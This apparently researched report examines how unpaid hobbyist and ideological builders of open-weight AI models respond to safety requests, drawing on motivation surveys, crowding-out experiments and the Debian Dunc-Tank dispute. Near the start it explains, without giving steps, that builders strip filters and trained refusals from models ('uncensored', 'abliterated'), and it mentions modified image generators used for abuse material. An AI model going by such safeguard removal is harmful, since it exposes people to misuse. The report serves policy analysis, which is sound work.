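# How hobbyist and ideological open-source AI developers respond to safety norms and restrictions

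## Who builds open AI models without being paid, and what are they asked to do?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, are published. Companies make most of the capable ones. Many of the people who then alter those models and publish the results do so in their own time, because they enjoy it, want the respect of other builders or believe in a cause. Researchers, governments, hosting sites and the companies ask these people to take precautions, but have few ways to make them comply. How unpaid builders respond depends partly on who they are and what the request is.

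### From a company's model to a home computer

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. They found that more models were derived directly from FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image generator from the company Black Forest Labs, than from any other model.

A hobbyist might make a descendant because she wants pictures that look like old railway posters, which the company's model draws badly. Training a new image model would take far more computing power than she owns, so she collects a few dozen scanned posters and uses them to train an adapter, a small add-on that pushes the model's output towards the poster style without changing the company's parameters. A home computer with a good graphics card is enough for this. She then uploads the adapter to a hosting platform, a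 site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people publish and download models, and strangers combine it with their own copies of FLUX.1-dev.

Her adapter is a derivative model, meaning one made by further training, merging or otherwise changing an existing model. Other derivatives come from fine-tuning, which changes the base model's own parameters using new data; quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory; and merging, which mathematically combines the parameters of several models without new training. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges on Hugging Face in February 2026. These are minimum figures because the researchers could recover family links for only 750,495 of the site's 2,556,240 models.

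The company's model may come with guardrails, which are trained behaviour or added filters that make it refuse harmful requests. When people use a model through a company's website, the filters run on the company's machines and users cannot change them. A hobbyist who runs the model on her own computer can delete the filters and, with some further training, remove the trained refusals too. Many builders advertise that they have done this. In late 2026, three of the first twenty entries on Hugging Face's *Models* page, sorted by what was trending, had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" means that the tendency to refuse has been cut directly out of the model's parameters. One of the three, an altered version of an image model from Alibaba's Qwen family, was listed with 2.18 million downloads. Filters are also popular, and the most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues'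 data detects explicit images.

The model also comes with a licence, which sets the terms for using, changing and sharing it. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use, and these two account for most of the licences that builders on Hugging Face report. Other licences forbid particular uses, such as harassment. The licence for Meta's Llama language models, for instance, includes an acceptable use policy, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) notes. When the hobbyist uploads her adapter, she can choose a licence for it, which may differ from the one she received. She can also write a model card, which describes how she made the model, what it is for, and its limits and risks.

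### Who the builders are

The railway-poster enthusiast is a hobbyist builder, someone who makes and shares models mainly out of personal interest, outside paid work. An ideological builder does it mainly to advance a belief, such as that AI should be free of central control. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside because they may upload nearly the same file. For example, a novelist might remove a model's refusals because they interfere with writing her crime scenes, while an activist might remove them because he objects to a company deciding what people may read.

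Volunteers also organise into groups. EleutherAI began on a Discord chat server, where members wanted to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT, and it released its first language model, GPT-Neo, in March 2021. BigScience was a far larger project. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) reports that more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 institutions helped build its multilingual, 176-billion-parameter model, BLOOM. But a company, Hugging Face, took a leading role in organising the project, and volunteers who belong to a university or firm are not quite amateurs. Academics publish models as part of their research and companies publish them for commercial reasons, though people who work for a university or company may also run a personal account in their own time.

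Online forums mix these groups further. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines, and describe its members as casual users, enthusiasts and industry practitioners. Some are "purists" who want a model's training data and code, or strict adherence to open-source licensing, before they will call it open source. "Pragmatists" welcome any release they can put to use. Members gave practical reasons for preferring open models, such as privacy and reliability, alongside a dislike of what they regard as censorship, so one person may well be both hobbyist and ideologue. (Surveys of motives, most of them from open-source software, give a fuller picture.)

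Platform statistics cannot separate the groups either, and no source gives a reliable count of hobbyists. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review of the site that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. This does not establish that hobbyists' share grew, because the "unaffiliated" label does not show whether an account's owner earns money from the work. The figures for online communities have the same weakness. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks lmstudio-community first among developers of recent models, with 16.4% of downloads, and classes it as an international or online organisation, though it shares its name with LM Studio, a desktop program for running models.

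### How large the ecosystem is, and who supplies it

Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and 3 million models by September 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the post in which the chipmaker's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the platform for about $12.9 billion. Most of those models have almost no audience. In the data that Osborne and colleagues analysed, covering 348,181 models, over 70% had no downloads at all and 1% accounted for 99% of the total. Longpre and colleagues, with a longer record that runs to August 2025, found that 2,875 models took 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's spring review attributes that 49.6% to the top 200 models, but the researchers had pooled the top 200 from each of 265 weeks.)

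Because use is this concentrated, a safety norm adopted by a few thousand popular uploaders would cover a large part of everyday use. But it would do little about an obscure model that ten people download to harass someone.

Capable base models still come mostly from companies because training one from scratch takes computing power on the scale of a data centre, which volunteers rarely have. BLOOM is an exception, but it needed an international collaboration. Adapting an existing model takes much less computing power, so unpaid work concentrates on adapting a few corporate releases. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivatives, by Hugging Face's count. Hobbyists therefore start with a company's choices about training data and guardrails, and decide what to keep or change.

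The open-weight models that hobbyists build on are not far behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private. In a May analysis, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In hacking and other cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings.

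Few hobbyists can run the leading models at home. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier systems within a year.

### What others ask of them

The requests come from a worry that once people have copied a model, nobody can recall it and its developer cannot see what they do with it. In an update on technical safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The steps behind the hobbyist's railway posters are technically similar to those that produce such a tool. Language models also raise security concerns. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the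 open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 per release.

Much of what developers are asked to do is safety work before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research on curating training data, on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and on tests that measure what a model can do after someone has retrained it for harm. These tasks are demanding even for a laboratory, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls the available techniques immature. Research on who carries them out tends to focus on prominent developers. For example, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the safety techniques reported for the most downloaded model from each of ten leading organisations, plus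 a set of image and video generators with documented misuse. For a hobbyist making an adapter in their spare time, the equivalent would be to check the training images, try some harmful prompts and write down the results.

Builders are also asked to show restraint in releasing their models. A builder might publish in stages, give the files only to people who apply, wait for someone else to test the model, or never publish it. The researcher Irene Solaiman, whom Osborne and colleagues cite, distinguishes six degrees of openness. Holding back requires no computing power, but it leaves the builder without an audience, at least for a while.

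Licences can limit how a model is used after release. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, let people share a model freely if they follow a list of use restrictions and pass the list on with any derivative. Licence audits have measured whether builders pass the list on. Such restrictions conflict with a principle that many open-source developers hold, that users should be free to run software for any purpose. When Meta called Llama 2 open source while limiting its use, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

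Finally, builders face platform and legal rules. A hosting platform can require labels, put a model behind an age check or remove it, and a legislature can penalize making or distributing certain models. A builder may have no choice about whether these rules apply, only about whether to obey them, evade them or move the model to another site.

### Why an employer's levers are missing

A company that wants a misuse test before launch can assign an engineer to it, pay for the hours, withhold approval until the results are in and dismiss anyone who publishes regardless. These measures don't work on a hobbyist, who has no manager or salary to lose and has to run the test in her free time. Most builders also have no teammate who might object. Osborne and colleagues examined a network of about 100,000 Hugging Face developers and found that 89% had not collaborated with anyone on a model.

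An unpaid developer still faces some pressure. A platform can close her account, a licensor can in principle sue her, criminal law applies to her as it does to anyone, and other developers can praise or shun her. But most of these pressures come after publication, when other people may already have copies of the model. Before publication, whether she takes a precaution depends largely on whether she thinks it is worthwhile.

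That makes it important to be clear about what counts as a response. Stated agreement means that a builder says a practice is right, in a survey or on a forum. Formal compliance means that the visible sign of the practice exists, such as a document or a licence label. Changed behaviour means that the builder does something she would otherwise not have done, or refrains from something she would have done. For the image-model hobbyist the differences might look like this:

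| Request | Stated agreement | Formal compliance | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work before release | She says builders should test for misuse | Her model card has a section on risks | She finds that the adapter makes sexual images of real people, and retrains it |
| Restraint in releasing | She says some models should stay private | She adds a request form to the download page | She turns down doubtful requests, or never uploads the model |
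| Limits on use in licences | She agrees that harassment should be off limits | She copies the base model's restrictions into her licence | She stops helping a user who breaks them |
| Platform or legal rules | She accepts that the site may set rules | She applies the label the site requires | She gives up the forbidden kind of model and does not move it elsewhere |

The presence or absence of a model card or standard warning doesn't show whether a builder checked her training images carefully. Large datasets mostly capture formal compliance, because a program can count cards and licence labels across millions of models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including many from large companies, and found cards of very uneven quality for 99.6% of them. Across the whole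 platform, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, the shortest of which was 11 characters long.

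## What motivates people who build and share without pay?

Whether unpaid builders think a precaution is worth their time probably depends on why they build. Researchers have asked open-source software contributors about their motives since the early 2000s, and most of the available quantitative data is about those contributors. Evidence about people who build AI models is newer and comes mainly from interviews and forum posts.

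### Enjoyment, obligation and outside benefits

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because the activity itself is enjoyable or feels right, and extrinsically motivated when they do it to get something separate, such as a wage. A hobbyist who trains an image model to draw railway posters has an intrinsic motive if she likes watching the style emerge, and an extrinsic one if she is filling a customer's order.

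Many motives fall between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. In internalised extrinsic motivation, a person pursues an outside benefit, such as skill or reputation, as her own goal. For example, a hobbyist may choose to learn how to train a model, a skill that is useful for other things but that she has come to want for its own sake.

Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, also use Siegwart Lindenberg's division of intrinsic motivation into enjoyment and obligation. Enjoyment is strongest in what the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called "flow", a state of absorption that people reach when a task matches their skill. Obligation means acting on principle or following a group's norms, so a volunteer can feel that she ought to do a job even if she finds it dull.

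*Carrots and Rainbows* (2012), by Georg von Krogh and three colleagues, is the standard review of motives in open-source software and draws on 40 studies published up to 2009. It groups ten motives as intrinsic (ideology, altruism, fun, and kinship, which means liking the people one works with), internalised (reputation, learning, reciprocity, and own use, which means the contributor needs the software) or extrinsic (career and pay). Other researchers classify motives differently. Lakhani and Wolf, for example, put learning under extrinsic benefits and reputation among other developers under obligation. Whether volunteers count as "mostly intrinsically motivated" therefore depends partly on the classification used.

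### What open-source contributors say drives them

In autumn 2001 and spring 2002, Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, the main hosting site before GitHub. About a third of the people they emailed replied. Nearly all respondents were men, their average age was 30, and 87% had received no direct payment for the project. But the researchers also counted developers as paid if they had worked on the project in office hours with a supervisor's knowledge, which brought the paid share to about 40%.

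Each respondent could pick up to three reasons for contributing. Among volunteers, 46.1% said the code was intellectually stimulating to write, 45.8% wanted to improve their skills and 37.0% needed the software outside work. 34.8% believed that source code should be open. Only 12.0% chose reputation among other developers, and 11.5% wanted to defeat proprietary software.

The researchers then tested which factors predicted how many hours people worked. A sense of creativity was the strongest positive predictor, with about twice the effect of being paid or liking the team. Sixty-one percent of respondents said the project was at least as creative as anything they had ever done. Still, all the factors together explained only 18% of the variation in hours, and the survey cannot show whether feeling creative makes people work longer or the other way round.

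Lakhani and Wolf also sorted respondents into four groups by their reasons. They numbered the groups, so the names in this table are only descriptive:

| Group | Share of sample | Commonest reasons within the group | Counted as paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work users | 25% | Need the software for work (91%) | 86% |
| Personal users | 27% | Need it outside work (100%) | 18% |
| Learners | 29% | Improve skills (72%), stimulating to write (69%) | 26% |
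| Believers | 19% | Owe something back for using open-source software (83%), code should be open (64%) | 32% |

Only 12% of the believers chose intellectual stimulation, which suggests that ideological contributors and hobbyists are fairly different people. But the limit of three answers exaggerates the gap, because someone who loves coding and believes in open code may have to leave one out. The researchers also excluded projects with a single developer to avoid "pet" projects. An adapter for railway posters is that kind of project, and most builders on Hugging Face work alone.

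Nearly two decades later, *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 242 contributors, 61% of them unpaid, reusing questions from Lakhani and Wolf's survey and two others of the same period. Learning ranked highest, with 93% agreeing that they contributed to improve their skills. On average, 91% agreed with statements about fun, 85% with those about altruism, and 28% with those about pay.

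The statements about ideology drew mixed support. Four in five respondents agreed that source code should be open, but limiting the power of large software companies ranked 16th of 21 statements and defeating proprietary software 18th. Reputation ranked tenth overall, but among the statements that both surveys included, it rose from last in Lakhani and Wolf's results to fifth in this one.

Before showing people any of these statements, Gerosa and colleagues asked them to say in their own words why they had started and why they continued. Needing the software was the most common reason to start, at 29.0%, but only 21.7% gave it as a reason to continue. Fun rose from 9.2% to 18.9%, altruism from 18.0% to 26.7%, and reputation from 4.1% to 10.6%. Ideology fell from 12.9% to 8.8%.

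While 80% endorsed open code when prompted, fewer than one in ten mentioned ideology unprompted as a reason to continue. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so the unprompted answers are probably a better guide to what keeps someone working, though people may leave out a belief they take for granted. The shift over time is also uncertain, because respondents had to remember their early reasons, sometimes from decades before, and the survey included only people who were still contributing, which excluded any ideologues who had quit in disappointment.

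More recent surveys add little on ideology. *What Motivates Whom?* (Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 208 software practitioners, 85 of whom had never contributed to an open-source project, and did not include ideology among its seven motives. Learning was again prominent, and contributors who did not work as software professionals highly valued helping other programmers. The importance of reputation varied sharply by region, with 69% of experienced contributors in Africa rating it highly against 13% in the Americas, though the African group was small. Most respondents came through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, so the sample may not represent people who contribute without pay.

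### Do people act on the motives they report?

*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) reviews 41 studies of open-source projects and similar collaborations, such as citizen science. It compares how strongly each motive correlates with the work people do and with their stated intention to keep contributing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Altruism correlated at 0.53 with intention but only 0.21 with work. Enjoyment correlated at 0.40 with intention and 0.24 with work.

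Intrinsic motives as a group had a wider gap between intention and work than extrinsic motives did, though this result is fragile because it depends partly on one dissertation with an unusually high correlation. Comparing studies by how they measured effort shows a similar pattern. The correlation between intrinsic motives and effort was 0.25 when people reported their own effort but 0.17 when studies used platform records, while the correlation for extrinsic motives was 0.28 with either measure. People may overstate their nobler motives, or the most devoted may overstate their hours.

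The pooled figures also weaken Lakhani and Wolf's argument that creativity is the main driver, because enjoyment predicted effort no better than reputation (0.26) or money (0.25). However, the figures don't measure the quality of the work, and taking a precaution depends more on care than on hours. Omidmand and Nosratabadi cite earlier research in which intrinsic motivation predicted quality better than incentives did, which would favour hobbyists. They could not pool results on ideology because few studies measure it and those that do define it differently.

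In *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024), Amit and Feitelson checked developers' answers more directly by comparing some of the 521 complete responses they received with the same people's activity on GitHub. Participants overestimated their productivity and the quality of their code and documentation. Only 5.6% rated their code quality below the neutral point. When model builders say they document their work carefully, their word is therefore weak evidence that they do.

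### What is known about AI model builders

There seems to be no comparable survey of hobbyists who build AI models. For the broadest study of motives, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Johan Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. Interviewees talked about widening access to AI, sharing knowledge and gaining recognition. Several wanted to serve languages that other models neglect. A member of Masakhane, a grassroots group working on African languages, said that African researchers had to pay for datasets of African material, which their universities considered too expensive, so the group created its own.

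The study also lists career benefits, competition with larger companies and a wish to reproduce closed models in the open. It does not list making models safer as a motive, but the researchers were asking about collaboration rather than safety.

These people are not typical hobbyists, because the researchers chose projects that were "beyond hobby-level". They started from heavily downloaded models and interviewed staff of companies such as Meta and of public institutions. Many of the interviewees' answers explain why an organisation releases models, which may differ from why an employee enjoys working on them. The evidence for personal passion is thin, and consists mainly of a guess by a developer at the Chinese company Ant Group that half of the country's open-source AI community were doctoral students who did little but sleep and work.

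Hobbyists are easier to find on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where Lee and colleagues analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025. Members valued privacy, reliability and being able to experiment without paying for each use. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens, the word fragments language models read, cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. Others wanted models for horror stories or erotic role-play, and compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut".

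Forum members also recognized unglamorous work, thanking people who compiled test results or made tools easier to use. When commenters challenged a builder's performance claims, the builder usually ran new tests or released an improved version. One member published a promising language model but lacked the means to train larger ones, so several others donated computing power.

Lee and colleagues mostly studied why people adopt open models. Someone may run a model for privacy but publish a modified version for different reasons. Their sample also overrepresents people who like to post, and some members earned money by selling custom models or installing systems for businesses.

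Even less is known about the motives of people who make image models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to detect adapters made for child sexual abuse material, cites research in which makers' motives ranged from harmless customisation to the deliberate creation of sexual content. Those with the worst intentions have good reason to avoid researchers, so interviews probably miss them. Here too, it is hard to separate unpaid work from paid work. On Civitai, users can post a "bounty", a request with a reward attached, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most bounties ask for adapters.

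### What each motive predicts about a safety request

These findings suggest how builders with different motives would respond when someone asks them to take precautions. These predictions are based mostly on software volunteers, and evidence about how people treat real requests could overturn any of them. They describe tendencies rather than types of person. Amit and Feitelson examined eleven motives and found that none was enough on its own to guarantee high motivation, so most builders likely have several at once.

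A builder who works for **enjoyment** will probably skip safety tasks that feel like chores. Typing two hundred harmful prompts into a model and recording the answers is well below her skill level, so according to flow theory it will bore her. She might still spend a weekend trying to break another builder's filter, or writing a program to find suspicious training images, because those are puzzles. If so, the form of a safety request should matter more than its importance. But removing a model's refusals is also a puzzle, so enjoyment does not inherently favour safety. A builder motivated by enjoyment should be less resistant to keeping a model private, because much of the fun is in making it.

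**Reputation** should make builders responsive to what their peers notice and admire. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that wanting recognition correlated with effort at 0.35 on platforms that display points, ranks or other markers of status. They found no correlation on platforms without such markers, though they had only three samples from those. Hugging Face displays downloads and likes, so publishing test results is likely to spread there if users reward it. Careful checks of training images are unlikely to spread this way because nobody sees them.

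Builders who want recognition are also likely to resist delay. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* notes that Hugging Face users move quickly from one new model to the next. Someone who waits a month for outside testing may therefore lose their audience. In a community that praises uncensored models, wanting recognition would also give builders a reason to avoid guardrails.

The effect of **ideology** depends on what the builder believes. A builder who believes that AI should be transparent has a reason to write a full model card and publish her training data, but also to object to restrictions on who can download the model. One who believes that AI should be free of central control may see a company's guardrails and use restrictions as the problem he set out to fix, and a penalty could confirm his view. A volunteer who wants speakers of a neglected language to have a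 good model might accept filters that those speakers want. Among software contributors, belief in open code is much more common than hostility to large companies, but it is unclear whether this is also true of model builders.

**Felt obligation** should lead people to follow rules they see as their own community's. Lindenberg argues that it is strongest when members do not seek private gain at one another's expense, so a request from fellow volunteers should carry more weight than the same request from a company that profits from their work. People may also do dull work out of obligation. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation with about 100 active members on its Discord server, collected more than 60,000 community responses to surveys assessing toxic text. But a builder who uploads models alone may not feel part of any group whose rules she should follow.

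Builders with altruistic motives will probably agree readily to safety requests but carry them out less often, because intending to help doesn't always lead to doing the work. Their response also depends heavily on whom they want to help. The thanks builders get usually comes from their users, who may be asking for fewer refusals, while a person harmed by a model may never learn who made it.

Someone who builds for her **own use** has little reason to test for uses other than her own, and will probably reject a precaution that makes the model worse at her task. The crime novelist who removed her model's refusals gains nothing by restoring them. Such a builder may also lose interest once the model works for her, as software contributors who came to fix their own problem often do, and then nobody updates its warnings. A builder who wants to **learn** should be more willing to test a model for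 misuse, at least at first, because she will learn much less from the tenth test than from the first.

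## Do outside rules and rewards weaken the wish to contribute?

Someone who wants unpaid developers to take more precautions can require the precautions or reward them. Standard economics suggests that either should help, because people do more of what is rewarded and less of what is penalized. But according to crowding-out theory, rewards, penalties and other controls can also reduce people's intrinsic motivation, sometimes so much that they do less than before.

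### How a reward or a rule can backfire

The economist Bruno Frey, who brought the idea into economics from psychology, distinguishes two effects. If a platform offers a hobbyist $20 to test her model for misuse, the money gives her a new reason to run the test but may also weaken the reason she already had. The result depends on which effect is larger, so a small payment can be worse than none. In a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), which Omidmand and Nosratabadi cite, pairs of Israeli school pupils collected donations for charity door to door. Pairs who only heard a speech about the cause collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were also promised 1% of the takings collected 154, and pairs promised 10% collected 219.

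Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways in which outside rules and rewards could weaken the wish to contribute. Deci and Ryan's explanation is that people want autonomy, the feeling that their actions are their own, and that someone who must do a task to earn a reward may start to feel that she is doing it for the reward. In 1999 they and Richard Koestner reviewed 128 experiments and found that people who expected a reward and had to earn it later spent less of their free time on the task. Praise tended to have the opposite effect. The decline in free time spent occurred only with interesting tasks, since a dull one offers little enjoyment to lose. Much safety work is dull, so paying someone to check training images should be less risky than paying her to build models.

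The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole focus on what people infer from incentives. The person who sets an incentive often knows something the other person doesn't, so an offer of money may suggest that the work is unpleasant, and an inspection may suggest that the inspector expects cheating. In later work, they added that rewarding an act changes what people can infer about the person who does it. An unpaid builder who spends a weekend testing her model shows other people, and herself, that she cares about misuse. If she is paid, nobody can be sure whether she did it for the money.

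The same theory predicts the opposite result when people see an intervention as supportive. Free computing time for misuse tests might increase a builder's interest, because it helps her do something she already thought worthwhile. A rule that builders wrote themselves is less likely to seem like a sign that outsiders distrust them. It may also reassure a careful builder that others will accept the same delay before publishing.

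### What happens when someone imposes a minimum

The best-known experiment on control is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). It paired students in Zurich as "principal" and "agent". The agent started with 120 points, worth real money, and the principal with none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received two for each. The principal could either leave the amount to the agent or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Agents stated what they would give in each case before learning the principal's decision.

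| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 | 48% |

Imposing a minimum forced selfish agents to give something, but it led many generous ones to give less. A minimum of 5 points raised selfish agents' contributions only a little and reduced generous agents' contributions a lot, while a minimum of 20 raised enough to make up for the loss. Most of the agents who reacted badly said that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. In another version, the experimenters set the 10-point minimum themselves, and agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it, so the restriction alone does not explain the drop.

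Later results are weaker. Matteo Ploner, Katrin Schmelz and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2012) repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions four times with 476 students. They mostly found small hidden costs, and their results largely conflicted with the original. Other economists reproduced the original drop in a similar game, but it disappeared when the minimum bound both players. Agents also reacted less badly when the control was not aimed only at them, or when it protected something the principal already owned. The effect of a rule seems to depend at least as much on who imposes it, and on whom, as on how strict it is.

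### When a company controls the project

In open source, the rules are often imposed by a company. *Motivation, Governance, and the Viability of Hybrid Forms in Open Source Software Development* (Sonali Shah, 2006) compared two software communities. One was a conventional open-source project run by its participants. The other was a "gated" community, Shah's term for one in which a company owned the code and controlled who could see it and on what terms they could use it.

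In both communities, most people came because they needed a feature the software lacked, and left once they had added it. A small group stayed, and over time their motive changed from need to enjoyment. These hobbyists were critical to the project's survival because they did jobs that might otherwise have gone undone and kept the code simple enough for others to work on. The company's control made this change in motive less likely, so developers who came with a problem still had a reason to contribute but less reason to stay.

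A project can lose future hobbyists this way while its current contributors carry on as before, and the loss may not show up for years. Unlike the damage in the Zurich game, this doesn't require anyone to become angry and quit. However, Shah compared only two communities and could not rule out that something other than company control, such as the type of software, explains the difference.

### Debian pays two of its volunteers

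Debian is a free operating system that about a thousand volunteer developers maintained in 2006. Its new versions were notoriously late. That September a group called Dunc-Tank said it would collect donations to pay the two release managers to work full-time on a version due on 4 December. According to LWN's *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org* (2006), the group planned to pay Steve Langasek for October and Andreas Barth for November. The group's members included Debian's elected leader, Anthony Towns. He told the journalist Tay (2007) that Langasek had been working up to 18 hours a day at a programming job and had little time left for Debian.

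Crowding-out theory came up on the first day of the argument. Byfield's *Proposal to fund Debian reveals debate about developers' motivations* reports that the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum pointed to research on paying volunteers that another programmer had collected, including the case of an Israeli day-care centre that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and the number did not fall back to its old level after the fines ended. Ted Ts'o, a Dunc-Tank member who also worked on the Linux kernel, replied that most core kernel developers had moved from volunteering to paid work and that he had seen no harm from it.

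Opponents tried to remove Towns and failed. That October, developers preferred a motion wishing funding projects success to one that withheld support, by 177 votes to 128 (Debian, *Results for General Resolution*, 2006). But twelve days later, 17 people, most of them Debian developers, attacked the scheme in *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"* (Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues, 2006), writing that it had led volunteers to leave, abandon software packages or cut back on security work.

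The signatories approved of companies paying people to work on Debian, as they had for years. They objected to having an employer and employees inside the project, and to a "two-class" system in which two people received money while the rest were expected to do much of the work for nothing. They also complained that supporters had spoken of covering living costs, while the donation page listed $6,000 for each manager.

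The payments did buy work. Towns said the number of release-blocking bugs fell from 200 to 100 while Langasek worked full-time, and from about 100 to between 50 and 75 during Barth's month. But the new version did not appear until April 2007. Barth wrote that some people who had done good work "reduced their involvement drastically" even before his paid month began, though he blamed the delay on the usual unfixed bugs. *Debian etch*, an insider's account of the release, lists the lost motivation alongside technical problems, such as freezing the software too early, with 116 serious bugs still open. Debian had also missed deadlines when it paid no one, so it is impossible to say how much of this delay the dispute caused.

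Some opponents protested by working harder. They set up a parody called Dunc-Bank and searched for bugs so thoroughly that the release would have to wait for the fixes. Towns thought this improved the finished product.

The people who lost motivation were therefore mostly those who had not received the money. Standard crowding-out theory is about the person who gets the reward. Gerlach, Wu and colleagues (2016) point out in *An Exploratory Study of Conflict over Paying Debian Developers* that research on paying volunteers had largely ignored colleagues who do similar work without pay. They surveyed Debian developers about the dispute and found that anger came from ideology, a sense of unfairness and a perceived misuse of authority. Developers' satisfaction with the pay in their regular jobs also played a part. Autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense explains only some of this, since nobody had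 told the unpaid developers to do anything new.

### When payment did no harm

Debian later accepted paid work. A company, Freexian, now pays developers for tasks that include long-term support, meaning security fixes for older versions. In a 2019 mailing-list discussion titled *paying people for Debian work*, Raphaël Hertzog, who had backed Dunc-Tank, wrote that he had learned from its failure that the leader should not decide alone who gets paid. Holger Levsen, who had signed the 2006 statement against the scheme, wrote in the same discussion that Debian accepted the long-term support work largely because the money stayed completely outside the project.

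A survey of 224 Debian developers found broad support for paying existing contributors and very little for bringing in outside contractors. Gupta and Sánchez (2023), in *Analysis of the Debian Developer Survey (2022)*, report that half of the respondents combined personal and professional work on Debian. Among those who wanted to spend more time on the project, 112 said they could, or perhaps could, do so if some of the work were paid. More than 80% supported paying for certain technical improvements, but fewer than 40% supported paying the people who process applications from new contributors. Respondents still worried that paid work could undermine the volunteer ethos. Freexian sponsored the survey, only 22% of eligible developers completed it, and it did not include anyone who had already quit the project over money.

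Studies of other projects also give little sign that pay undermines enjoyment. Jeffrey Roberts, Il-Horn Hann and Sandra Slaughter (2006) followed contributors to the Apache projects, which make widely used web server software. Paid developers contributed more than average, and the researchers found no evidence that pay reduced intrinsic motivation. But people who dislike being paid may never take a paid job, so the study could understate any harm pay does to motivation.

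GitHub's Sponsors scheme, which lets users give money to developers, is closer to what a hobbyist might encounter. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that most sponsored developers said the money motivated them, though they were dissatisfied with the amounts. Those who did not join mainly said they did not need sponsorship or that they contributed for non-monetary reasons. Annamaria Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, analysed the activity of about 100,000 GitHub users. Developers who joined the scheme produced more after its launch. But once they received a sponsorship, they started fewer new projects and did less community-oriented work, though their coding effort did not fall.

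If the same happened among model builders, donations would keep them releasing models but might reduce the time they spend answering questions or helping others, and that work is closer to safety work than coding is. Paying for a specific safety task would avoid part of this problem, because the money would go to the work that might otherwise suffer.

### Who leaves when everyone faces the same chore

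A compulsory chore can also drive volunteers away simply by taking up their time, even if they feel the same about building. Suppose that 100 volunteers publish models on a site, and the site starts to require paperwork that takes each of them three dull hours a year. Their enjoyment is measured by how many dull hours a year they would accept to keep publishing. Casual builders would accept two, regular builders five and devoted builders nine. A builder leaves if the paperwork takes more hours than she would accept.

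Suppose instead that half of each group also resent the rule as a sign of distrust, which spoils three hours' worth of enjoyment for each of them. Each then loses the equivalent of six hours in total.

| Group | Enjoyment, in dull hours | Before the rule | After, if nobody resents it | After, if half resent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular | 5 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Devoted | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
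| All | | 100 | 60 | 40 |

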